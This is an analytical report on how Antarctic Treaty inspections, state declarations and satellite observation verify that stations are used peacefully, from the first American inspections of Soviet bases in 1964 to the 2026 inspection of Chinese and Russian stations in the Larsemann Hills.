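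States disagreed more sharply over whether to complete the checklist before the inspectors arrive. Argentina, France, Germany and the United States saw advantages in having the information beforehand. Argentina and France already fill in the form for their own stations, and France and the United States update theirs every year. Argentina argued that less paperwork on the day leaves more time for looking around. Australia noted that no state has a legal duty to complete it in advance. Norway objected that inspectors find the most interesting information on the spot, and that it might be better not to fill in everything from other sources first.

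Argentina has the stronger case on fuel or sewage, because figures for tank capacity are tedious to collect and inspectors can spot-check them. Norway's objection carries more weight on military use, because inspectors with a completed form may spend their few hours confirming its contents and miss whatever the station has left out. Even then, the form is useful because it commits the station to written answers that inspectors can test. In their 2017 working paper, the three governments recommended that the Consultative Meeting discuss annual updates.

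### The report

After the trip, the inspecting state drafts a report and sends each inspected government the part about its stations for comment, as the Environmental Protocol requires. In 2020 Australia included details of the comments it received in the chapter on each station. The inspected government can correct mistakes or explain anything the inspectors misunderstood, but it has no veto over the report.

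The British-led team finished its inspection in March 2005 and presented its report to the Consultative Meeting in Stockholm in June. The team had found poor fuel storage at several stations, and COMNAP agreed to survey fuel storage across all the national programmes and report back the following year.

An inspected state does not have to follow the recommendations, which Argentina described in 2017 as only the opinion of the party that made them. France and the United Kingdom suggested inviting inspected states to report after two or three years on what they had done. Most governments that commented wanted some way to track progress. The United States was more cautious, noting that states have limited resources and may think a station's operators know better than a visiting team.

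### Proposals for reform

Press and McGee propose more aerial inspection and the use of "new airborne technologies". They argue this would extend inspections to more places and help states with few ships and aircraft. Their example is an Australian flight in January 2011 over Leningradskaya, a Russian station that had closed as a year-round base twenty years earlier.

They do not mention drones by name, but ASOC did in 2017, along with body cameras and satellite photographs taken over time. It said the equipment must be safe and not interfere with a station's work. The treaty's clause on aerial observation does not require a pilot on board, so drones probably qualify. A drone could show that a station had a new antenna and which way it pointed, but not what was connected to it.

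CSIS, which concentrates on security, recommends that the United States inspect every three to five years, use its own transport, and pay more attention to dual-use equipment such as telescopes and satellite ground stations. American officials would first analyse the information from earlier inspections and declarations, and inspectors would then visit the most important sites to verify it. CSIS also suggests a joint inspection by the United States and China, modelled on the joint American and Russian inspections of 2012. These proposals would strengthen the check on peaceful use more than another revision of the checklists would, and they need no new agreement in the Consultative Meeting.

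Several proposals from 2017 would make inspections cheaper or easier. Australia proposed "neighbourhood inspections" by countries already working nearby. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition suggested that a state could invite inspectors from several countries to its own stations and provide their transport. It admitted that this would remove any surprise, but inspectors could then reach places that few countries can reach on their own.

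The Environmental Protocol also allows the Consultative Meeting to appoint inspectors itself. France pointed out in 2017 that the Meeting had never done so. France thought such inspectors could help identify the right targets and encourage more countries to take part. The 2017 working paper recommended only that the Meeting discuss the option.

Before the Meeting could appoint its own inspectors, it would have to agree on procedures, and any consultative party could block that agreement. These inspectors would have an environmental mandate under the Protocol. They could enter the same buildings as national inspectors, but a government could object that the purpose of a sensitive antenna was outside their mandate.

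## What inspectors reported during the Cold War

New Zealand, Australia and Britain carried out the first Antarctic inspections in 1963, and all three inspected stations belonging to their ally, the United States. American inspectors entered Soviet stations in January 1964. The early reports are friendly in tone, and the inspectors found nothing wrong, so the reports' value as evidence depends on who the inspectors were, what they looked at, and how long they spent looking.

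### The first inspections

The United States announced in September 1963 that it would inspect, and by 20 November it had appointed nine observers. Officials in Wellington then indicated that New Zealand might send an inspector to look for defence installations, "including nuclear weapon sites", according to *N.Z. May Appoint Polar Base Inspector*, a newspaper report from that month in Papers Past. New Zealand finished first, having inspected McMurdo and the American station at the South Pole by the end of the year, according to CSIS.

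New Zealand's inspection of American stations was a weak test for hidden weapons because the two countries were close partners in Antarctica. Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, explained in hearings printed as the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Antarctica Report-1965* (1965) that the American programme had its advance base at Christchurch and supported some of New Zealand's own operations on the ice. But the visit made American stations the first to receive inspectors, which probably made it harder for Moscow to object when its own turn came.

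The Americans had been preparing for more than two years. According to the *Volume Summary* by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the department's main concern in Antarctica under President Kennedy was putting Article VII into practice. The Defense Department wanted to verify that other countries, particularly the Soviet Union, were not engaged in military activity there, and to protect the classified material on its own ships.

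The nine American observers had a wide range of skills. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1963) announced that they included two of its biologists: John Buckley, who coordinated its work on pesticides, and Victor Scheffer, a specialist in seals. Four others came from the State Department, including John Guthrie, who headed its office for Soviet affairs. The other three were a Defense Department geophysicist, a science official from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Jack Ruina, a professor of electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

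Seven of them travelled to Antarctica in two groups, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. One group visited Argentine, Chilean and British stations. The other, made up of Guthrie, Ruina, Scheffer and an interpreter, Michel Ivy, visited French, New Zealand and Soviet stations. This second group therefore had one member who knew Soviet policy, one who could interpret the electronics and one who could question Soviet staff in Russian. Few later teams were as well equipped to look for military activity.

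In instructions quoted by CSIS, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the inspectors to "bear constantly in mind" that every state active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative towards the United States, and that American policy was to keep it that way. According to CSIS, the United States also hoped to show the Soviet Union that on-site inspections need not be hostile, and so to improve the chances of later arms-control agreements.

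Rusk's instruction to preserve the hosts' goodwill made diplomatic sense, but it also gave the inspectors a reason to leave small doubts out of their report. An inspector who insisted on seeing inside a locked room risked offending the hosts.

### Inside the Soviet stations

On Sunday 12 January 1964 the four observers in Guthrie's group flew 706 miles from McMurdo to Vostok, a Soviet station deep in the interior. *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* (1964), in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, reported that they took seats on the first of three flights carrying US Navy construction workers and equipment to Vostok. The Americans were to build a 130-foot antenna there for a joint study of cosmic rays. The observers stayed overnight and left on the third aircraft.

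The two governments knew what the large antenna at the Soviet station was for because they were running the experiment together. An outsider who knew only that a foreign navy was building it there might well have suspected a military purpose, and a one-day inspection of such dual-use equipment might not have settled the question.

The Soviet staff also had some warning. Vostok must have been expecting the American aircraft, if not the inspectors on board. The observers planned to fly on to Mirny, the main Soviet base, on 13 January, but the flight was delayed. On 14 January, before they arrived, The Press reported that the flight would probably leave that day. CSIS nevertheless describes the early American inspections as surprise visits.

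By 18 January the group had inspected Vostok, Mirny and New Zealand's Scott Base and had stopped briefly at the American station at the South Pole, according to The Press' *Antarctic Inspectors* (1964).

The observers submitted their findings in May, and the State Department published them that month as *Report of United States Observers on Inspection of Antarctic Stations* (1964). President Johnson sent the report to Congress in September as part of House Document 358, a longer account of American policy in Antarctica. The report takes up eight pages there, according to a reference in *Inspection Experience Under the Antarctic Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. That left little space to describe individual buildings or radio sets at the stations of six countries.

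At the end of 1966, American officials said that no inspection had found any irregularities and that all twelve signatories were keeping to the letter and spirit of the treaty. They added that they did not expect to find any, according to The Press' *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* (1966). Cleveland had been more impressed that the inspections had happened at all. He had told the House subcommittee that this was "a striking fact in itself", given the trouble governments had had over inspection in other parts of the world.

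### Who inspected whom

The United States appointed nine new observers for its second inspection, including a specialist in missile and rocket design, two officials from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department's country director for the Soviet Union, and an expert on bird and mammal conservation. In the 1966–67 season, American teams visited Argentine, Australian, British, French, Japanese, South African and Soviet stations, according to the catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of State's *Report of United States observers on inspection of Antarctic stations* (1967). After two inspections, the United States had visited stations belonging to nine of the other eleven signatories, all except Belgium and Norway.

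Countries other than the United States inspected much less. According to The Press, they had made five inspections by the end of 1966, all of American stations. New Zealand, Australia and Britain each made one in 1963, and Argentina made one in 1965 and another in 1966.

CSIS counts 13 inspections before 1985, eight of them American. If CSIS and the newspaper counted in the same way, the other five are the five on the newspaper's list, and only the United States carried out inspections between 1967 and 1984.

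Before 1985, only the United States had inspected Soviet stations, so the evidence that they were peaceful came from a single government, though one with strong reasons to look hard and to publicise a violation. The evidence on American stations is weaker. Three allies and Argentina had inspected them by 1966, but then nobody did for about 18 years, although the US Navy ran their supply operation.

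### The voyage of the *Polar Sea*

In *Inspection of non-U.S. stations in Antarctica*, Scully describes the sixth American inspection, which he led in January 1980 as director of the State Department's polar office. His team had two naval officers and two officials from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They flew from Christchurch to McMurdo and boarded the Coast Guard icebreaker *Polar Sea*, which was about to sail along the Antarctic Peninsula to Ushuaia in Argentina. Helicopters from the ship took them to each station.

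The team began on 27 January at Rothera, a British station that another American team would inspect in 2006. It visited Argentina's Almirante Brown on 29 January and Chile's General Bernardo O'Higgins on 30 January. On 31 January it visited two stations on King George Island, Poland's Arctowski and the Soviet Union's Bellingshausen. It finished at Argentina's Esperanza on 1 February.

According to Scully, the team saw nothing at any of the six stations that violated the letter or spirit of the treaty. Every station welcomed the team warmly, including Bellingshausen, although relations between Washington and Moscow had collapsed a month earlier, when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Scully called the inspections "official, yet friendly, visits", and the system evidently kept working despite the collapse in relations.

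His account gives much less detail about what the team examined. The Chilean army ran O'Higgins and the Argentine army ran Esperanza, so the inspectors must have met soldiers at both, but Scully does not mention them. His conclusion implies that the team regarded them as the kind of military support that Article I allows, but he does not explain how it reached that view. He also does not list any weapons, vehicles or radio equipment. The British-led team of 1993 gave readers far more detail to check, including a record of a single rifle and its ammunition at Faraday.

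### Sailors and a reactor at McMurdo

The US Navy's presence at McMurdo raised the same question on a larger scale. Representative Rogers Morton, who had visited the American stations, told the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs in 1965 that the programme needed ten military personnel for every scientist. Keeping one investigator there for a year cost $240,000 in logistics. Anyone judging by the number of military personnel would have called McMurdo a naval base.

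Morton rejected any ordinary comparison with an overseas military base, and he was right under the treaty as long as the sailors were there to support research. But the United States also wanted influence in Antarctica. Rear Admiral David Tyree, a former head of the US Antarctic Projects Office, had told Congress that the more basic reason for being there was to keep the United States in "a preeminent position". Wanting influence does not breach Article I, but Tyree's remark shows that the activity at a station can be a poor guide to a government's reasons for paying for it.

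The Navy's nuclear reactor at McMurdo tested a different part of the treaty. It ran from 1962 to 1972, according to McGee and Shibata (2026), in *Beyond Article V*. Cleveland explained that it was meant to supply heat and power and reduce the station's dependence on expensive oil. It would soon also power a desalination plant. Three years after the reactor started up, Morton complained that the Navy was still struggling to bring it to full production.

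McGee and Shibata point out that Article V's ban on nuclear explosions does not cover a controlled reaction in a power plant, and they take the McMurdo reactor's ten years of operation as confirmation that the treaty permits reactors. New Zealand's inspectors visited McMurdo in 1963, when the reactor was already there. No known inspection report calls the reactor a violation. In 1966 the United States said that inspectors had found no irregularities, a statement that also covered visits to American stations. This is only indirect evidence of what foreign inspectors thought, since it came from the government that owned the reactor.

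Inspectors could easily confirm that the reactor existed and supplied a research station. Compliance with the treaty's ban on disposing of radioactive waste was harder to check. A reactor produces spent fuel and contaminated material, and its operator had to take all of it out of Antarctica. To verify this, an inspector would have had to compare the fuel arriving with the waste leaving over several years. Article VII gives no right to see records of these shipments, and a visit of a few hours could reveal little more than whether there was an obvious dump nearby.

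Smaller nuclear devices were even harder to find. Both the United States and the Soviet Union used generators powered by decaying radioactive material at remote automatic stations, according to McGee and Shibata, and the last known ones were removed from Antarctica by 2015. These generators were also legal, but inspectors would have had to visit each unstaffed site to confirm what was there.

### Why the Soviet Union did not inspect

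The Soviet Union had wanted a say in Antarctica for years before the treaty. On 7 June 1950 it sent a memorandum, published in translation as *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950), to the United States and six other governments that were discussing the continent's future without it. Moscow claimed a right to take part in any settlement, partly on historical grounds. The CIA described the memorandum as a protest against a 1948 American attempt to put Antarctica under international control without Soviet participation.

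The 1959 treaty gave the Soviet Union the place it had demanded, with the same vote as the United States, and the Soviets accepted inspection as part of the bargain. Soviet diplomats seemed pleased. According to the US State Department, the Soviet ambassador made a point of telling the American delegation at the 1962 Consultative Meeting that the treaty should be an "example" to other agreements. If the Soviets had turned American inspectors away from Mirny eighteen months later, they would have damaged a treaty that served them well.

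That explains why the Soviet Union let inspectors in but not why it sent none of its own. *Inspections in Antarctica* considers how differences in countries' wealth, science and transport affected their ability to inspect. These differences matter for a small country with no icebreaker, but the Soviet Union ran a station at Vostok and could surely have reached McMurdo. It also had an open invitation. Cleveland told Congress that American stations were open to the other parties "whenever they care to come".

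A political explanation is more convincing. As CSIS suggests, Soviet opposition to inspections elsewhere probably played a part, since sending inspectors to American stations would have been awkward while Moscow was resisting inspections in other arms-control talks. Moscow may also have thought it had little to learn, because the treaty required the Americans to declare their expeditions and military personnel in advance, and joint projects such as the one at Vostok brought the two programmes into regular contact. Both explanations are inferences from Soviet behaviour.

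The United States and the Soviet Union had equal inspection rights. The United States repeatedly sent inspectors to Soviet stations, but the Soviet Union never inspected the US Navy's activities at McMurdo.

### What the visits could detect

The early inspections were well suited to finding an unconcealed military base. Several people walking around a small station for most of a day would have been unlikely to miss a fortification, a missile launcher or a company of troops on exercise. American observers also had a strong incentive to report any of these at a Soviet station. Their reports are therefore good evidence that the stations they entered had none of these in plain view at the time.

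The purpose of research was much harder to see. A bill before the House subcommittee in 1965 would have set up an American Antarctic commission that could do research on "matters relating to the national defense" at the request of any government agency. The State Department opposed the bill as unnecessary. Under such an arrangement, an inspector could have watched a scientist measure the earth's magnetic field without learning who had asked for the results, because the instruments and daily routine would look the same whether the data went to a university or a navy. Cleveland told the subcommittee that research on the magnetic field might prove vital to telecommunications, including satellite systems.

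Inspectors also saw each station only briefly. The 1980 team visited Bellingshausen and Arctowski in a single day. Troops could have trained at either station a week earlier or later without the team knowing.

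## What inspectors have reported since 2012

American and Australian inspectors have entered several Chinese and Russian stations since 2012, and none of their inspections has led to a known formal finding of a military violation. The results are much more reliable for things anyone walking through a station could see, such as weapons and soldiers, than for dual-use equipment, which has become the main American worry about China's stations.

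### The joint inspections of 2012

The United States and Russia carried out two joint inspections in 2012. In January their team went to New Zealand's Scott Base, Italy's Mario Zucchelli station and Concordia, which France and Italy run jointly. The December trip included China's Zhongshan and India's Bharati, both in the Larsemann Hills. Bharati was new. India established it in the 2012/13 season, according to a management plan for the hills in the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *ATCM XXXVII Final Report*.

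Lukin (2022), in *Россия и США в Антарктике* ("Russia and the USA in the Antarctic"), writes that relations between the two countries have worsened steadily since 2008. He adds that they have kept finding common ground in Antarctica, and hopes that this experience can serve as an example elsewhere.

A finding of no violations is more credible from two rivals than from either alone, since an American inspector has little reason to cover for China and a Russian inspector has little reason to cover for Italy. But both sides have to agree on the wording of a joint report, so it may omit a suspicion that only one side holds. A joint team was also little use for checking the two countries' own stations, the ones that interested Washington and Moscow most.

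China carried out an inspection in 2015, only its second. Having used its right to inspect, it would find it harder to object in principle to foreign inspections of its own stations.

### The American inspection of 2020

In early February 2020 American inspectors inspected three stations on the Ross Sea: South Korea's Jang Bogo, Italy's Mario Zucchelli and the site on Inexpressible Island where China was building what became Qinling station. They also inspected an airfield and a specially protected area, according to CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* The stations had about 36 hours' notice.

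The team had full access and found no weapons. It found military personnel at the Italian and Korean stations, which is not in itself a breach. Treating the presence of soldiers as a sign of a violation would have cast suspicion on two American allies. HSToday reported that the State Department later thanked staff at the inspected sites for their help.

Australian inspectors had examined Jang Bogo and Inexpressible Island a month earlier, and neither government announced a military violation at either site. The matching results make it less likely that one team missed something large. They are weaker evidence that nothing small or movable was there, because each team stayed only briefly and the second gave advance notice.

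The Americans' main request to China was to complete the comprehensive environmental evaluation for its project on Inexpressible Island, where it was already building. The Environmental Protocol requires this evaluation for any project likely to have more than a minor or transitory impact. The government planning the project must send a draft to the other parties for comment and finish the evaluation before work begins.

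China submitted an evaluation to the treaty's secretariat in 2021, and CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* based its diagram of the site on that document. China owed the other parties the evaluation whether or not anyone inspected the site. Although the sequence looks like a response to criticism, the inspectors may have sped up the submission or had no effect on it.

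China opened Qinling station in February 2024. That November, it sent two icebreaking research ships and a large cargo ship south, mainly to build the remaining supporting infrastructure. CSIS reported plans for satellite antennas that could serve civilian research as well as military and intelligence work. Inspectors found no weapons when they visited in 2020, but the station was still under construction, so their finding is poor evidence about what the antennas do.

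### Australia's inspections of 2020 and 2023

Australia's 2020 inspection covered more of the continent. Besides the Korean and Chinese sites on the Ross Sea, its team inspected Germany's Gondwana station, Russia's Molodezhnaya, Belarus's Mountain Evening and China's Taishan, which no inspector had visited before. The team flew about 2,000 kilometres from the Ross Sea to Casey, then went on to Davis, which it used as a base for reaching Taishan on the inland plateau, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*.

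Kim Ellis, who led the team, reported "a high level of compliance" in a statement published by the Australian Antarctic Division. He also praised the research and operating practices that the team had seen. A "high" level of compliance could still include minor breaches, such as a leaking fuel drum or a missing permit, but an inspector would be very unlikely to use the phrase for a station with a hidden weapon.

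The team also visited six stations without inspecting them: McMurdo, Scott Base, Mario Zucchelli, Zhongshan, Bharati and Progress. A host can decide what to show a visiting delegation but is legally required to open every part of a station to inspectors. At Zhongshan, Bharati and Progress, Ellis and the staff discussed cooperation in the Larsemann Hills, which Australia, China, India and Russia manage together under the Environmental Protocol.

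Progress station had never been inspected when a team of appointed Australian inspectors visited in 2020. The team had the right to look anywhere, but Australia chose to hold talks instead. That may well have been sensible, since Australia has to work with its neighbours there every summer. But a list of the stations Australian officials entered that year would overstate how many they inspected.

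The results of an inspection can quickly go out of date, even at an old station such as Molodezhnaya. The Russian Antarctic Expedition's *Сводка о деятельности* (2026), a weekly summary for mid-January compiled from the reports of station leaders and ship parties, describes staff bringing the base back into operation for the season. They had put a bulldozer, two snowmobiles and two diesel generators back into service and connected the living and working buildings to the power supply, and they were preparing to install a small telephone exchange. On 19 January they began full programmes in geophysics, aerial surveying and ecology. Nothing in the summary suggests a military purpose, but an inspection six years earlier could not have covered any of this work.

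The same summary says staff at Mountain Evening were measuring the atmosphere and surface with lasers, radiometers and spectrometers for Belarus's national space programme. An inspector could identify such instruments within minutes, but would have to ask in Minsk to find out who uses the measurements, and Antarctic inspectors have no rights there. Belarus must admit inspectors but cannot send any because it is not a consultative party. It asked for that status at the 2026 Consultative Meeting, which did not reach consensus on the request, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

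In December 2023 Australia inspected France's Dumont d'Urville station, the French-Italian station Robert Guillard and a French supply ship. France inspected Australia's Casey station the same season. The two countries are close partners in Antarctica, so these inspections were a weak test for hidden military activity.

### The American inspection of January 2026

The next American inspection was in January 2026, when a team spent five days inspecting Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills. At the time, American officials were concerned that China was using its research stations for military as well as civilian purposes, according to a former White House official cited by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

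The Chinese station was Zhongshan, as Newsweek's *Pole to Pole* confirms, and the Russian one was Progress. Bharati is India's station in the hills. The Australian station was probably Law Base, a small summer facility that Australia runs with the Romanian Antarctic Foundation. The other three operate all year. The Hiroshima Consultative Meeting's communiqué refers to sites "including" the four countries' stations, so the team may have inspected other sites too.

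The inspectors came from several agencies, including the State Department, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense. The Defense Department's presence fits the purpose of the trip, because an inspector who knows military communications should at least be able to recognise equipment with no obvious place at a research station.

Muntean calls the inspection unannounced, but some people outside the American government must have known about it, because Australia and New Zealand provided the logistics. In 2020 the American team travelled on an American icebreaker. The Modern War Institute commentary describes the change as a sign of declining American access, and notes that the United States is also giving up its last dedicated Antarctic research ship. Relying on Australia is awkward when an Australian station is due for inspection, though an inspection of a Chinese or Russian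 station can still be a surprise.

Only the first station inspected can have been taken completely by surprise, because the stations keep each other informed. Zhongshan and Progress are neighbours, and in the week of the inspection the Russians noted that Zhongshan's staff had started to widen a road and lower a pass, which would stay closed until 30 January. The stations could easily have passed on the news that American inspectors had arrived.

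### A day at Progress

The Russian Antarctic Expedition reported the inspection in one sentence of its weekly summary. It wrote that a five-person commission from the United States worked at Progress station on 20 January "under the environmental protocol".

Its brevity is useful evidence about access. Although relations between Moscow and Washington had been very poor since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the station's staff admitted an American team that included Defense Department representatives and recorded the day as routine. American inspectors had a similar experience at Bellingshausen in 1980.

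The summary also states that Progress had no environmental or safety violations. This was the station's own assessment rather than the inspectors', and it appears before any mention of the Americans.

The reference to the environmental protocol is more puzzling. In its announcement of 22 January, quoted by Muntean, the State Department said the inspection aimed to check compliance with the rules on "prohibited military activities and mining" and on safe operation and research. The Russian staff may have shortened a longer explanation, or the inspectors may have introduced themselves in the least provocative way. Which agreement the inspectors cited could matter in a dispute, because an inspector would need Article VII of the treaty to justify inspecting a radio room.

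### What came of the 2026 inspection

The American government has not announced a military violation at any of the four countries' stations. Muntean, writing eight days after the announcement, mentioned no breach and presented the inspection as proof that the treaty gives countries that use it useful oversight and deterrence.

The United States then submitted its report to the Consultative Meeting, which met in Hiroshima from 11 to 21 May. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the parties "welcomed" the report. China and Russia are both consultative parties, so this suggests that the inspected governments accepted the inspection as a normal use of the treaty. Welcoming the report was not a judgement on the stations themselves, and the Meeting made no formal finding on whether they were peaceful.

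A later American statement weakly supports the same conclusion. When Newsweek asked whether there would be more inspections of Chinese and other stations, the State Department replied that it was committed to using inspections to "help verify all parties remain in full compliance". It probably would not have said "remain" if the United States had just found a military installation at Zhongshan. Still, this is diplomatic language, and officials might not mention a suspicion that they could not prove or that rested on secret intelligence.

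In a public reply to the general charge of military use, a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington said that China's activities were "consistent with the stipulations of the Antarctic Treaty System", the Modern War Institute reports. The statement contains no explanation of any particular piece of equipment.

Satellite navigation is an example of why such an explanation would be hard to check. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, cites a report that Zhongshan and three other Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's counterpart to GPS. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known position that helps correct errors in the satellite signals. Inspectors could easily find one, but its presence would be unremarkable because the management plan for the Larsemann Hills lists GPS tracking among the ordinary research at the stations there,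 alongside meteorology and seismology. A visit cannot establish whether the Chinese military benefits from the receiver's data.

Claims about personnel are also hard to check. Newsweek quotes a claim by Alexander Gray, a former White House national security official, about undeclared Chinese military staff, but he offered no evidence for it. Inspectors can count the people at a station and ask what they do, but they would struggle to identify an officer who wears civilian clothes and whose colleagues describe him as a technician.

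### Criticism that a station can answer

Inspected governments can respond visibly to environmental criticism. China filed an evaluation for the station on Inexpressible Island. After the British-led inspection of 2005 found poor fuel storage, the national programmes agreed to survey their tanks. In both cases the inspectors named a specific fault, and another government could later check whether anyone had dealt with it. Inspectors can also raise these faults with a host much more easily than a suspicion of spying, which may be one reason reports contain so many of them.

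A government accused of misusing an antenna has no equivalent document to file. It can deny the accusation, as the Chinese embassy did, or offer more access than the treaty requires, such as access to the data the antenna receives. An inspecting state that still has doubts can return, but six years passed between the last two American inspections.

The Consultative Meeting negotiates behind closed doors, so outsiders have also had to wait to learn how governments discuss these matters. The wait is now shorter. Walters (2026) reports in *Antarctica's 'Ice Curtain' actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released in record time* that the minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out less than a month after it ended, following a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. Faster publication gives researchers and other governments a better chance to compare an inspector's criticism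 with the reply before the next season begins.

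## What declarations and outside observers add

Between inspections, governments rely on other states' declarations about their own activities and on what can be observed from a distance by satellites and outside analysts. Every member must file declarations each year, so declarations could cover far more of Antarctica than inspections do. But governments almost never fill in the military entries.

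### What a state has to declare

For many years governments gave the advance notice that Article VII requires through diplomatic notes. The treaty secretariat has run an online information exchange system since 2008, according to Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026), and the notices governments enter there become public. In 2012 the Consultative Meeting decided that members would use this system.

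The *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023) contains the current list of what states must report. Each state files its plans before the season, preferably by 1 October, and an annual report afterwards on what it did. It can update its permanent information on stations, ships and aircraft at any time.

In the military entries, a state gives the number of officers and enlisted personnel in its expeditions, the number and types of armaments, and the type, purpose and coordinates of other military equipment. For naval ships, it lists the voyages, ports, areas of operation and purpose, and for military aircraft, the type and planned flights. An inspector with a complete filing could go to the stated coordinates and check what was there.

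Research rockets have their own entry, which covers the launch site, direction, maximum altitude and impact area. Advance notice of these launches is especially useful because they could look like weapons tests from a distance.

The declaration list has no entry for a civilian satellite dish. The entry for a station covers details such as its location, operating season, accommodation and medical facilities. Governments must list what their automatic observatories record, but they have to declare a satellite ground station as military equipment only if they consider it military. Because a government can honestly leave out a purely scientific antenna, an omission doesn't show whether an antenna has a hidden military use. CSIS suggests that the United States consider proposing more entries if the current ones provide too little information.

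Ships raise a similar problem of classification. MEXT's outline of Japan's report for April 2025 to March 2026 lists the *Shirase* as an observation ship. Japan's navy operates it, which the treaty allows. The description fits the ship's work, but readers could not tell from it alone that the crew was military.

States outside the treaty are not required to give notice of their activities in Antarctica. In 2023 the head of the secretariat told the Consultative Meeting that one such state had approached him about possible activities there. The Meeting asked the secretariat to inform members immediately if any such state announced plans to work in Antarctica.

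### Missing reports

The share of annual reports that governments filed had fallen from 94% to 72% by the 2023 meeting, according to a review by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty. If those percentages refer to the 29 consultative parties, the number of reports fell from about 27 a year to 21. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 had filed every year for the previous ten years. The reports that governments did file usually left out some topics, including some that the treaty requires.

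China had the worst reporting record among the major Antarctic powers. It filed nothing for 2017 to 2022, although by early 2024 it had submitted reports for the two latest seasons. Construction of Qinling station began in 2017, so the gap covered most of the building work. Other governments could still learn about the project from China's environmental evaluation and the two inspections of the site in 2020. In their report that year, the American inspectors noted a "significant disparity" in how much countries used the information exchange system.

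CSIS argues that China's failure to report calls its motives and capabilities into question. The missing reports are documented, but any military motive for them is an inference. Military personnel and equipment are among the topics that almost no party reports. If governments with nothing to hide routinely leave these entries blank, China's blank entries are poor evidence of concealment.

A blank is equally poor evidence that a station has no soldiers, because the government may have sent none or an official may not have filled in the form. Leaving blanks also weakens any complaint about undeclared personnel, since the accused government could probably point to similar gaps in the accuser's filings.

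The secretariat suggested some ordinary reasons for the decline. Governments might find the data hard to obtain, misunderstand the request or see little use for the information, and national programmes might struggle to assign and train staff to do it. These reasons are plausible for monitoring data or lists of research projects but less convincing for troop numbers, because a government should know how many soldiers it has sent. However, the polar institute that files the report may have to get the number from a defence ministry that has little interest in the form.

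At the 2023 meeting, some governments complained that others had not tried hard enough. All agreed that the system should be simpler. The changes they adopted that year covered research plans, past research and cooperation agreements, but not the military entries. The secretariat also planned more training and a tool to show which sections each government had completed. CSIS wants a neutral body such as the secretariat to report on compliance every year, which would at least make repeated gaps more embarrassing.

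### The 2026 resolution

The Consultative Meeting returned to the problem in Hiroshima in May 2026. According to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it discussed ways to improve the system and adopted a resolution recommending that consultative parties "redouble efforts" to use it. The ministry's summary mentions no penalty for a government that still files nothing.

The Strategist's *Amid discord and disagreement, the Antarctic Treaty System is failing* (2026), an opinion piece from an Australian security think tank, calls the resolution "at best, simply a restatement of existing treaty obligations". That is a fair description of its legal effect, but the resolution could still help if it leads governments to give their polar institutes more staff or better access to military information.

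The filing rate will be a better test of the resolution than its wording. Annual reports for the year to March 2026, due by 1 October, were the first to fall due after it was adopted. A return to 94% would be a real improvement, but whether governments had started to complete the military entries would matter more for the check on peaceful use. Reports that cover only wildlife and waste would raise the filing rate without adding information about military personnel.

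Press and McGee see reporting as part of "mutual assurance", in which states keep to the rules more readily when they can see that others do. On that view, widespread failure to file does damage even if nobody is hiding anything, because each government loses an easy way to reassure the rest.

### Satellite images and open sources

Satellite images show construction well. The best commercial satellites can distinguish objects well under a metre across, so an analyst can pick out foundations, fuel tanks, roads, vehicles and large antennas. A series of images can show roughly when each appeared. The analyst doesn't have to travel to Antarctica or warn the station, so satellites are particularly useful for remote sites such as Kunlun.

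CSIS has followed the construction of China's Qinling station in satellite images, but its diagram of the site came from China's environmental evaluation. Images show a building's outline but not its intended use, so outside analysts relied partly on China's own account. A large structure that appeared in the images but not in the evaluation would have given governments a good reason to inspect. A match between the two shows only that the visible construction followed the published plan.

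Images are also useful only if someone is looking for them. Muntean writes in the CSIS paper that Qinling may have surprised some commentators, although work on it had started years before it opened.

Much of what matters does not show up in satellite images. Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and clear skies, and much of Antarctica is dark for weeks or months each winter. Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud, but their images are harder to interpret. Neither kind can show what is inside a laboratory or who employs a person walking between buildings. Many stations cover their antennas with domes to protect them from the wind, and the domes also hide the size of each dish and where it is pointing.

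Declarations could fill some of these gaps. An analyst who found a new dish in an image could look up its stated purpose and then ask inspectors to check it. But no annual report was available for most of the years when China was building Qinling, and even a full one would not have had to include a civilian dish.

People on the ground are another source of evidence. Press and McGee credit non-governmental organisations with a significant part in the fight against illegal fishing in the Southern Ocean. Tour operators and visitors may also see breaches of the rules. Ten consultative parties and one other member answered a secretariat questionnaire on collecting evidence of non-compliance, and they often required very different kinds of evidence. The 2023 meeting therefore asked the secretariat to draft guidelines for operators and visitors, with a list of national authorities to contact. The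 guidelines may well produce better reports of disturbed wildlife or dumped waste, but tourists are unlikely to see inside a station's communications room.

### The antennas at Qinling

China's Qinling station, where CSIS has reported plans for satellite antennas, is a useful example of the dual-use problem because the basic facts are not in dispute. President Xi Jinping said in 2014 that China intended to become a "polar power", and China has opened three of its five Antarctic stations since 2009.

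Scientists have ordinary reasons to put a satellite antenna in Antarctica. Many weather and research satellites orbit from pole to pole and pass close to the South Pole about every 100 minutes, so a ground station at high latitude can collect their data much more often than one near the equator. Many military reconnaissance satellites use similar orbits, so Antarctica is also a good location for an intelligence agency's antenna.

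The allegation is that Qinling's antennas could support military or intelligence work, for instance by communicating with Chinese military satellites or intercepting other countries' signals. The public case rests mainly on what such equipment can do, who owns it and where it is. This justifies an inspection, but it does not show that anyone has used the antennas this way.

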